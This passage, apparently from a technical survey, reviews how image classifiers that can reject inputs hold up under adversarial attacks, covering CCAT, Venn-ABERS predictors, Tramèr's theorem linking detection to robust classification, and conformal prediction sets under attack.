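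Stutz and colleagues set each network's threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly. They then ran seven kinds of attack, including ones that maximised confidence in a wrong label, and kept the most confident adversarial example found for each image. The table covers images for which the network accepted at least one version within the budget, and gives the share of these for which it accepted a version with a wrong label. All three networks could reject images, and training for the two trained on attacks used only the first L∞ budget listed for each collection.

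| Images and budget | Standard training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 (seen) | 100.0% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.9% |
| MNIST, L2 3 | 100.0% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| SVHN, L∞ 0.03 (seen) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L∞ 0.06 | 100.0% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, L2 2 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.03 (seen) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
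| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

A confidence threshold on a standard network gave essentially no protection. Almost every image had an altered version, within the allowed perturbation size, that the network accepted and mislabelled.

CCAT had a clear advantage against attacks it was not trained on, except at the larger L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, where it failed on more than 90% of images. It was also more accurate than adversarial training on clean images. Before any rejection, its CIFAR-10 error was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for standard training.

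The L2 error figures for SVHN and CIFAR-10 are too low, however. For images of this size, an L∞ budget of 0.03 permits an L2 change of at most about 1.66, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can make every change that the L∞ attacker can. Given the errors that the L∞ attacks found, the true error under the L2 budget can't be much below 68.4% on CIFAR-10 and must be about 39% or more on SVHN. The L2 attacks found only 52.2% on CIFAR-10 and 29.0% on SVHN.

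Another result from the same tests suggests why. On SVHN, the best single attack on CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst case for each image across all 84 attack runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Goodfellow had recommended counting this way because, if two attacks each fool a different half of the images, an attacker who tries both can fool the classifier on every image, even though each attack alone has a success rate of only 50%. When new runs keep producing new errors, as they did with CCAT, further runs will probably produce more.

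Stutz and colleagues also tested images that began as random noise and were then adjusted to raise the network's confidence. The standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 83.3% of them, and CCAT accepted none. The Mahalanobis detector, which fits a bell-shaped density to each class's features, accepted 2.4%. But its error was 94.1% under the L∞ attack with a budget of 0.03, so a detector's success on noise, even noise tuned to fool it, was again a poor predictor of its success on attacked photographs.

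### Retests of CCAT

Chen and colleagues attacked CCAT again in 2023 and measured its robust accuracy with rejection. On colour images, this accuracy was much lower under a stronger attack than under a weaker one.

| Images | Seen attack, weaker | Seen attack, stronger | Unseen attack, weaker | Unseen attack, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
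| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

CCAT's protection dropped most under unseen attacks, and resisting those attacks was the main reason to use it. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, it had appeared to generalise largely because the attacks used to test it were too weak. On MNIST it kept most of its protection, which fits the earlier pattern of defences that work only on digits.

Even where CCAT succeeds on MNIST, it can reject digits that have barely changed. Chen and colleagues found that for 99.3% of test digits, CCAT rejected some altered version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02. This follows from the target distribution, because with a training budget of 0.3, a change of 0.02 already lowers the target for the true class to about 55%. A forced-label classifier could label most digits correctly after such a small change, but the usual measure counts CCAT's rejections as full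 successes.

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, make the same complaint about rejecting on low confidence in general. They instead use several networks, each answering a yes-or-no question about groups of classes. If the string of answers differs from a class's code in only a few places, the system corrects the string and returns that class. Otherwise, it rejects the image. In their comparison with CCAT, this greatly reduced rejections in some settings but produced some wrong labels.

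### Venn-ABERS predictors

Softmax outputs are not guaranteed to be accurate probabilities, even on clean images. *Detecting adversarial manipulation using inductive Venn-ABERS predictors* (Peck, Goossens and Saeys, 2020) uses a better-founded measure of uncertainty. A Venn-ABERS predictor, which is related to conformal prediction, gives two estimates of a probability instead of one. The paper's version works only for problems with two classes.

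1. Compute the network's score for a set of held-out images with known labels.
2. Add the new image's score to the list as if its label were 0. Fit a curve for the share of 1s at each score, with the condition that it never falls as the score rises. Its value at the new score is p₀.
3. Do the same as if the label were 1, which gives p₁.
4. Return ⊥ if p₁ − p₀ is greater than a limit β. Otherwise return the more probable label.

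Suppose the held-out set has 100 images labelled 0 with scores near 0.01 and 100 labelled 1 with scores near 0.99. A new image scores slightly higher than all of them. If its label were 0, the curve would have to average it with the 100 images labelled 1, so p₀ is 100/101, or 0.99. Since p₁ is 1, the gap is 0.01 and the predictor accepts label 1. A new image with a score of 0.5 has no nearby images to average with, so p₀ is 0, p₁ is 1, and the predictor rejects it.

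If new images are exchangeable with the held-out images, at least one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among images given a probability of 0.9, for example, 90% have label 1. Attacks break exchangeability, so this guarantee no longer holds under attack, and neither does conformal coverage. The rule also uses only the image's score, so an attacker who can give an image the same score as an ordinary member of the wrong class will get the same answer as that member.

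Peck and colleagues tested this themselves with static attacks, existing attacks on the complete system, and a custom attack that aims for the score of a suitable held-out image from the other class. The table gives the share of correct clean predictions that the rule rejected and the share of wrong predictions that it accepted under each attack.

| Task | Correct clean predictions rejected | Wrong accepted, static | Wrong accepted, existing attacks on the full system | Wrong accepted, custom attack |
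|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Cats and dogs | 24.1% | 61.1% | 40.8% | 100% |
| T-shirts and trousers | 3.1% | 0.03% | 22.0% | 100% |
| Planes and cars | 26.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 100% |

The rule rejected every digit image altered by static attacks, including the 54% that the predictor would have labeled correctly, so it did not separate mistakes from correct answers. Under the custom attack, it accepted every wrong prediction. No attacked images ended in a harmless result on three of the tasks, and fewer than 2% did on cats and dogs.

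Peck and colleagues reply that the custom attack, which had no fixed budget, had to make larger changes. They describe nearly all of its L∞ changes as obvious, though some of the L2 changes were still invisible. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to make attacks harder, but it doesn't support their conclusion that attacks aware of the detector have "very limited success". That conclusion fits some of the existing attacks but not the custom one. Their comparison with adversarial training is also weak. The rival networks were trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3 even on colour photographs, ten times the budget in the CCAT tests, and their accuracy on clean images of cats and dogs fell to 55%.

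The results also depend heavily on the limit β. Peck and colleagues first chose it using examples from seven attacks. When they used only one attack for planes and cars, the share of correct predictions on clean examples that were rejected fell from 26.8% to 4.6%, but the share of wrong predictions accepted under existing attacks on the full system rose from 5.2% to 30.3%.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

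An attacker can also do harm by changing only the classifier's confidence. Lowering it on a correct answer causes a needless rejection, and raising it on a wrong answer makes the classifier accept a mistake it would have rejected. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked the network EfficientNet this way. Under their strongest attack, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong, although its labels, and therefore its accuracy, had not changed. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, distorted confidence similarly in other networks, including with attacks that could only query the model, and found that existing defences and their own gave limited protection.

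Current systems that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) got a confidence check to accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected, without changing the answers of the four models they tested.

Robust accuracy with rejection does not measure two kinds of harm. If an attack makes the classifier reject an image it had classified correctly, the metric counts the rejection as a success. If an attack makes the classifier accept a mistake it had rejected, the score stays the same because the clean image already counted as a failure, even though the purpose of a confidence threshold is to prevent accepted mistakes.

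## The proof that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

Attackers broke the rejection rules described so far one at a time, which leaves open whether a better rule would work. Tramèr proved a limit that applies to all such rules, whether they use densities, an extra class or confidence. The proof converts any classifier that can abstain and resists every attack of size ε into one that always gives a label and resists every attack of size ε/2. The new classifier is far too slow to run, but building it takes no further training data. A very good rejection rule would therefore imply a very good robust classifier, which years of research have not produced.

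### Two points on a line

Suppose the data consist of two points on a line, one at 0 with label A and one at 1 with label B. A classifier that cannot abstain has to switch from A to B somewhere between them. If it switches at 0.5, both points are safe against any change smaller than 0.5. Moving the switch protects one point better and the other worse.

A classifier with a reject option can answer A at 0, B at 1 and ⊥ everywhere else. An attacker must then move one point all the way to the other to get a wrong label accepted, so both points are safe against any change smaller than 1. Rejection therefore doubles the safe distance. It can't increase that distance further, because an A moved by 1 is identical to a clean B.

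Real classes are spread out, and a useful classifier must accept nearly all of their members, so the gain is usually smaller. In the earlier speckle example, the density-based classifier withstood larger changes than the one that had to pick a label, but always less than twice as large.

### The theorem and its proof

Tramèr calls a classifier with a reject option a detector. If d(x, x′) is the distance between two images, the robust risk with detection of a detector f is

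R_det(f, ε) = P( f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ).

This is 100% minus the robust accuracy with rejection. For a forced-label classifier g, which has no ⊥ to return, the robust risk is

R(g, ε) = P( g(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ).

By the theorem, if R_det(f, ε) = β, then one can construct a forced-label classifier g with R(g, ε/2) ≤ β. If f's rejections count as errors, g makes no more errors than f on clean images. Given a possibly attacked image z, g works as follows.

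1. Run f on z. If f names a class, return that class.
2. If f returns ⊥, search for any image w within ε/2 of z that f accepts, and return f's label for w.
3. If no such image exists, return a label at random.

Suppose f is robust at ε on an image x with true label y. The attacker changes x into z, where d(x, z) ≤ ε/2.

- If f accepts z, it must label it y, because z is within ε of x.
- If f rejects z, the search in step 2 will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and f accepts x.
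- The search may find some other image w instead of x. By the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Since f accepts w and w is within ε of x, f must label it y.

Therefore g returns y in every case. It succeeds at ε/2 on every image where f succeeds at ε, so its robust risk is at most β.

Suppose ε is 0.98 and an attacker moves the point at 0 on the line to 0.4. The detector rejects 0.4. The slow classifier then searches up to 0.49 away, from −0.09 to 0.89. This range includes the point at 0 but not the one at 1, so the classifier returns A.

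Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits one bit as either 000 or 111. The receiver can detect an error if noise flips one or two digits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can also correct the error if only one digit was flipped, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The theorem also turns limits on ordinary classifiers into limits on detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a robust risk of at least β at a budget ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have a robust risk with detection of at least β at 2ε, because otherwise the construction would produce a classifier with a robust risk below β at ε. Tramèr writes the detector's budget as ε/2 here, but his theorem implies 2ε.

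### The converse

A forced-label classifier g that is robust at ε/2 also yields a detector f that is robust at ε. Given an image z, f searches for an image within ε/2 of z that g labels differently from z. If f finds one, it returns ⊥. Otherwise it returns g's label for z.

If g correctly labels an image x and everything within ε/2 of it, the search around x finds no other label, so f accepts x and gives it the correct label y. If an attacker could find an image z within ε of x that f accepts with a wrong label, g would have to give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of z. But the image halfway between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so g would have to give it both labels, which is impossible.

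On the line, a classifier that switches at 0.5 is robust at distance 0.49. The detector built from it rejects everything between 0.01 and 0.99, so an attacker who starts at 0 and can move by 0.98 cannot reach the region where the detector accepts B.

This detector has a drawback that the first construction avoids. It labels a clean image correctly only if g gives the correct label to every input within ε/2 of it, so its clean accuracy equals g's robust accuracy. If g labels 90% of clean images correctly but only 60% robustly, the detector labels just 60% of clean images correctly.

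A practical version already existed. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes networks with a procedure for proving that no change within the budget alters the label. A detector can use this procedure instead of the impossible search, rejecting any input for which the proof fails. It then catches every adversarial example within the budget, though it also flags some clean images.

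Rejecting images near a boundary can also help an attacker who doesn't know where the boundary is. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, shows that in two-class problems, an attacker can infer from each such rejection that the boundary is close. In the worst case, the attacker can then map the boundary with far fewer queries than if the classifier had rejected the same share of inputs at random.

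### Applying the theorem to sets of labels

A detector returns one class or ⊥, so the simplest way to apply the theorem to a set-valued classifier is to treat a set with one label as an answer and every other set as a rejection. The theorem then applies unchanged, but a set with several labels on a clean image counts as an error even if it contains the true label. In the earlier example with 100 pictures, robust accuracy with rejection could therefore be at most 82%, although coverage was 90%.

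The proof requires null sets on clean images to count as errors too, because the search in step 2 is sure to succeed only if f accepts the clean image. If the clean image got the null set, the search might find nothing, or only images that the classifier assigns to another class. At 50% coverage, half of the clean images get sets that lack the true label, so Hechtlinger and colleagues' classifier can't have a robust accuracy above 50%, however many attacked images get the null set.

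The 2019 claim uses a looser standard, which counts any set containing the true label as a success. Tramèr doesn't discuss sets, but his argument extends to this standard. Suppose a classifier returns a set containing the true label for a clean image, and either the null set or a set containing the true label for every version within ε. Given an attacked version z within ε/2 of the clean image, we can intersect all the non-empty sets that the classifier returns for images within ε/2 of z. Those images are all within ε of the clean image, so the intersection contains the true label. The clean image is one of them, so the intersection is no larger than the clean image's set.

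If the 2019 claim held against every attack of size ε, one could therefore in principle undo any attack of size ε/2 and get a correct set no larger than the clean one. For images whose clean set has one label, this is ordinary robust classification.

### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Few of the detectors' papers had reported robust risk with detection, so he estimated it for most of them by adding three rates: clean images that the classifier mislabels, clean images that the detector flags, and attacked images that the detector misses. The sum may count an image twice, so for the attacks tested it can overstate the errors but not understate them. He then compared each detector's accuracy at ε with the accuracy at ε/2 of the best forced-label classifier he knew of.

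The table gives six of the comparisons. Several of these detectors model class-conditional densities of a network's features, as Hechtlinger and colleagues do. They include the detectors from Feinman and colleagues, *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017), and *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

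| Detector | Images and budget ε | Accuracy with rejection at ε | Best forced-label accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| *GAT* | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* | CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

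For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier that must label every input and is more robust than any then known. An earlier workshop version of Tramèr's paper counted 10 of 13. He describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of the 12, but the margin was only four percentage points for Grosse and colleagues, seven for Feinman and colleagues, and two for an ImageNet detector (7% against 5%).

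Hechtlinger and colleagues gave no budget for their 2019 claim, so it isn't in the table, but the ImageNet figures give a sense of scale. The classifier that Tramèr used for comparison was right on 55% of ImageNet photographs at an L∞ budget of 1/255 and on 30% at 5/255. If the 2019 claim held for 75% of photographs at 10/255, it would imply a slow classifier that returned correct sets for 75% at 5/255. That 75% isn't strictly comparable with the 30%, because a set with several labels is easier to get right than a single label.

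### Miller and colleagues' detector

Miller and colleagues detect attacks by comparing the network's class probabilities with those implied by class-conditional densities of its features. Suppose the network gives an image of a panda 99% for "bus" and 1% for "panda". If the features are atypical of buses and rather typical of pandas, the densities might give 30% for "bus" and 70% for "panda". The detector measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is about 2.6 here. For a clean image of a bus with the same network output, but 98% and 2% from the densities, it would be about 0.004. The strongest version of the detector applies this test to pairs of features in three layers of the network.

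This improves on Feinman and colleagues' rule, which checked only whether the features were unusual for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 81% of images altered by static Carlini–Wagner attacks and flagged 12% of clean ones.

Unlike most of the 14, Miller and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector. At best, this attacker got a wrong label accepted in about 25% of attempts, at an L2 distance of about 2.9. Tramèr's 75% appears to be the remainder, without subtracting the 14% of clean images that the detector flagged at that setting or the 10.5% that the classifier mislabelled. Subtracting those as well leaves about 50%, still well above the 30% that the best forced-label classifier achieved at a distance of 1.45.

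The attack was probably weak. It changed one colour value at a time and kept the changes that helped. At a distance of 2.5, fewer than 40% of its attempts fooled the classifier, whether or not they evaded the detector. Carlini and Wagner had fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of about 0.2.

### Lee and colleagues' detector

Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis detector, which models each class's features with a bell-shaped density. Each class has its own mean μ, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, far too many to estimate reliably from the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this shortage of examples as the reason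 for sharing the matrix.

For an image with features v, the score is

M = max over classes c of −(v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c).

This score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in standard deviations. With one feature, a class mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a value of 85 is 2.5 standard deviations away and scores −6.25. The detector adds the scores from several layers and rejects images whose total is too low.

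When the classes share a covariance matrix, Bayes' rule gives posteriors of exactly the softmax form. The density model can therefore label images about as well as the original network, and it can also reject images far from every class. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the density model rejected 96.4% of house-number photographs while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

The attacks in the paper were all static. When Lee and colleagues set the layer weights using examples of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the detector ranked a random image attacked that way as more suspicious than a clean one 95.8% of the time. When they set the weights using only FGSM examples, that figure fell only to 93.9%, but the figure for DeepFool fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

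Lee and colleagues tested fixed attacks and didn't claim robustness to every attack within 20/255. Tramèr treats their results as if they approximated the worst case. The 20/255 also appears to be the average change that the Carlini–Wagner attack made (0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1), rather than a limit on each change. Still, Stutz and colleagues found that this kind of detector had an error above 90% at less than half of 20/255, which supports Tramèr's doubts about the 81%.

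### Certified detectors

Proofs allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the strength of anyone's attack. A certified classifier comes with a guarantee for each image that no change within the budget will produce a wrong label. Interval bound propagation is one way to get this guarantee. It replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker can reach, then calculates the resulting ranges through the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The image is certified if the true class's score stays above all the others for every value in the final ranges.

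*Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) added an abstain class to this method. An image is now certified only if, for every perturbation within the attacker's budget, each wrong class scores below either the true class or the abstain class. Tramèr compared the paper's CIFAR-10 results with those of the forced-label classifiers in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019).

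| Detector's L∞ budget | Certified with rejection | Forced-label classifier's budget | Certified without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The close match is consistent with the idea that rejection doubles the distance a classifier can withstand, but the theorem doesn't require the match, as Tramèr acknowledges. Given unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget, so it wouldn't be surprising if a slow certified classifier beat the fast ones.

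The match also reflected the results available at the time. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) reports that using several abstain classes instead of one raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5%. This is consistent with the theorem, which would imply a better but slow classifier at half the distance.

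Much of the gain from using several abstain classes may come from easier proofs. A network with several abstain classes is equivalent to one with a single abstain class and an extra layer that merges them, but interval bounds get looser with every layer. In a small example with 400 points, certification failed for 13 points with two abstain classes and for 21 with one abstain class and the extra layer.

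### Objections to the argument

The classifier in the proof would take far too long to run. For a detector with a budget of 8/255, step 2 has to search all changes of up to four brightness steps in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers. That allows up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A sceptic could therefore accept the theorem and still see nothing odd in a detector that implies an excellent classifier, because that classifier is unusable.

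Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computation on each image. They seem to lack data instead. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the classifiers still make errors on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues also proved, for an artificial problem, that robust classification needs more data however much computation is available. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, and other researchers have constructed artificial problems in which computation is the obstacle.

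Even a rough search could test whether a detector is as robust as its inventors believe. If it is, any accepted image that the search finds within ε/2 of an attacked image must have the right label. Any such image with the wrong label is an adversarial example that the detector misses, so the defender's search can also serve as an attack.

The theorem also requires a distance metric, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. Distances based on norms such as L∞ and L2 satisfy it, but adversarial patches, where the attacker may repaint one small block of pixels, don't. One patch can turn x into z and a second patch elsewhere can turn z into w, but x and w then differ by two patches, and the attacker is allowed only one.

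Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof also requires a point halfway between two images, which may not exist under some metrics. Suppose distance is the number of changed pixels, and two images with different labels differ in one pixel. A classifier that labels both correctly is robust at a distance of ½, because no change is that small, but no detector can label both correctly and be robust at a distance of 1. With L∞ or L2, the average of the two images is such a halfway point.

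The detection claims are implausible but could still be true. The published abstract of Tramèr's paper says only that the comparison casts "some doubts" on the 12 results, and the paper leaves open the possibility that a detector's inventors made a breakthrough without noticing. Past evaluations of defences make that unlikely. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a handful of hundreds of proposed defences have held up, because weak attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist. The 2017 retest had already broken several of the 14 detectors.

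One of the 14 claims can be ruled out without relying on plausibility. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues appeared to reach at least 74% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace a 4 with a real 9.

Better robust classifiers would make some of the claims less surprising. The classifiers in Tramèr's comparison date from 2021 or earlier, and modest progress since then would close the gaps of two to seven points. To match Miller and colleagues' claim, accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.45 would have to rise from 30% to 75%. But a better classifier would not be evidence that the old detector worked, because the attacks its inventors tested it against would be no stronger.

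### The value of a factor of two

Gaikwad concludes from the theorem that rejection is "no easier than robust classification". Computation aside, that is true when the classifier faces only half the detector's budget, as Gaikwad notes. At equal budgets, rejection can be much easier. For example, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a detector can reject but a classifier that must label every image can only guess at.

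For less extreme budgets, the value depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right on 79% of images at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 85% at 2/255, so a detector that achieved the full doubling at 4/255 would gain about six points. At an L2 budget of 2, the same kind of classifier was right on only 10% of images, but at half that budget its accuracy was between 36% and 66%. The doubling would add at least 26 points there, but a detector built by the converse construction would be no more accurate on clean images than the classifier was at half the budget.

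Certified networks have gained much less at a fixed budget. At 8/255, the best forced-label network in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reached 33.1% certified accuracy, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues' network with an abstain class reached 36.4%. Both mislabelled or rejected more than half of clean images.

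## What attacks do to conformal prediction sets

Hechtlinger and colleagues score labels by p(x|y), but most conformal classifiers use the posterior p(y|x), which any trained network already estimates. These classifiers return every label whose softmax output reaches the calibrated threshold. An attack on such a classifier is more likely to remove the true label from the set or fill the set with wrong ones, and will seldom empty it.

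### When a posterior-based set is empty

Softmax outputs add up to 1, so any probability that an attack takes from the true label goes to other labels. The prediction set is empty only if no label's probability reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, this requires at least seven labels, because with six, at least one must have a probability of 1/6 or more, which is above 0.15.

Suppose a four-class network gives a photograph logits of 4 for "panda", 1 for "bus" and 0 for each of the other two classes. An attack lowers the panda logit and raises the bus logit by the same amount.

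| Change to each logit | Panda | Bus | Each other class | Set at threshold 0.5 | Set at threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | {panda} | {panda} |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.04 | { } | {panda, bus} |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.02 | {bus} | {bus} |

At the higher threshold, the set is empty only when the change is between about 1.42 and 1.58. An attack that stops as soon as the label switches would end in that range, but one that keeps raising the network's error continues past it. At the lower threshold, the set is never empty. It contains both labels for changes between about 0.67 and 2.33, and only the wrong label for larger changes.

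High thresholds are common when the network is accurate. If a network labels 97% of clean images correctly and the user asks for only 90% coverage, the threshold must exclude the top label on at least 7% of the images even though that label is correct. The other labels score lower and are excluded too, so these images get the null set without any attack.

Another popular score, called adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities of the labels that rank above a given label, plus a random fraction of that label's own probability. A label enters the set if this total is within a limit. With a limit of 0.9, an image whose top label has a probability of 0.99 gets the null set about 9% of the time, while an image whose top label has a probability of 0.5 never does. Because this score gives null sets to the images that the network is most certain about, a null set is not a warning of an attack.

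### Lost coverage

In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured how much coverage an ordinary posterior-based classifier loses under attack. They calibrated on clean images for 90% coverage, then attacked only the test images, using PGD with full knowledge of the network. The L2 budget was 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 0.25 for ImageNet. A change of 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR image moves each pixel value by about half a brightness step.

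Coverage fell to 27.27% on CIFAR-10, 29.24% on CIFAR-100 and 38.02% on ImageNet. These figures don't distinguish empty sets from sets containing only wrong labels. But PGD keeps raising the network's error after the predicted label has changed, so by the reasoning above, most failures were probably sets of wrong labels.

PGD defeated the conformal step without any adjustment. It raises the training loss, which depends on the softmax output for the true label, and the conformal classifier uses that same output. An attacker who knows nothing about conformal prediction therefore already makes close to the best attack on its coverage. An attack on density-based sets has to target a different quantity. Gendler and colleagues describe Hechtlinger and colleagues' score as more robust in practice, though without a guarantee under attack. The 2019 experiment supports this description for untargeted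 attacks, but its targeted attacks removed the true label from most sets.

Gendler and colleagues offered a formula for how low the ordinary method's coverage could fall under attack, but Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, found a mistake in the proof. The formula uses a coverage level that depends on the calibration scores, but the proof relies on a theorem that holds only for levels fixed beforehand. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* had repeated the mistake. Massena and colleagues instead count how many images in a separate sample would keep their true label in the prediction set under every permitted change. After a correction for chance, the resulting limits on coverage hold for all attack budgets at once.

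### Larger sets after calibration on attacked images

Coverage collapses in these tests because the threshold is set using clean images. If the defender instead calibrates on images altered by the same attack, the calibration images and new images are exchangeable again, and coverage returns to about 90%. However, the prediction sets get larger, because a threshold loose enough to include the true labels of attacked images also includes every wrong label that scores higher.

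Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrated prediction sets this way and attacked the networks with PGD at the common L∞ budget of 8/255. For networks without adversarial training, coverage held, but the sets grew to include nearly every class on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On clean images, the same networks' sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels, respectively. Sets as large as those under attack still meet the 2019 claim's standard but are almost useless.

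Adversarial training made the sets much smaller. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack at the same budget. Coverage was between 91% and 95%.

| Images | Classes | Correct top label under attack | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 47.75% | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 24.89% | 14.29 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 257 | 43.41% | 23.73 |
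| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 23.34% | 17.75 |

Getting more top labels right did not always shrink the sets. MART, a later variant of adversarial training, was more accurate under attack on all four collections, but its sets were also larger on all four, with 25.01 labels instead of 17.75 for the birds. Liu and colleagues make a similar claim about another variant, TRADES, but their figures don't support it. Its sets were smaller on the three collections where it was more accurate, and larger on the birds, where it was less accurate.

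Set size also depends on where the true label ranks when it isn't first. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the training to give more weight to images whose true label ranked near the top but not first. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average prediction set from 14.29 labels to 11.61.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* describes an attack that aims to enlarge prediction sets by ranking as many wrong labels as possible above the true one. Any set that contains the true label must then also contain those wrong labels, whatever the threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to know the coverage level.

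In tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, again with attacked calibration images, the size attack enlarged prediction sets only slightly more than PGD did. For a network trained against FGSM, sets averaged 2.00 labels on clean images, 7.07 under PGD and 7.29 under the size attack. For a TRADES network, the averages were 1.51, 3.97 and 4.02. For a network trained with another method, AutoAttack produced larger sets than the size attack (7.71 labels compared with 7.34).

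AutoAttack is the standard attack for testing accuracy, but it usually enlarged sets less than PGD did. Under AutoAttack, the FGSM-trained network returned only 5.77 labels on average. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network returned 14.29 labels under AutoAttack and 23.79 under PGD. This is probably because AutoAttack can stop once the top label is wrong, while PGD keeps pushing the true label down the ranking. Set sizes measured with AutoAttack alone may therefore understate how much an attack can enlarge the sets.

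### Calibrating for an attack of unknown strength

Both of those studies assumed that defenders could calibrate on the exact attack they would face. In November 2025, Qian and Xing tested what happens when the attack is stronger or weaker than the one used for calibration. They calibrated a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, then varied the strength of the test attack and the budget used in adversarial training. The target coverage was 90%.

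| Training budget | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, 8/255 | Coverage, 14/255 | Labels per set at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |

In the first three rows, coverage changes slowly with attack strength. Even the network without adversarial training stayed within two points of the target for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255, so a rough guess at the attacker's strength was good enough. But its prediction sets had to include about eight of the ten labels, and about 70 of the 100 on CIFAR-100.

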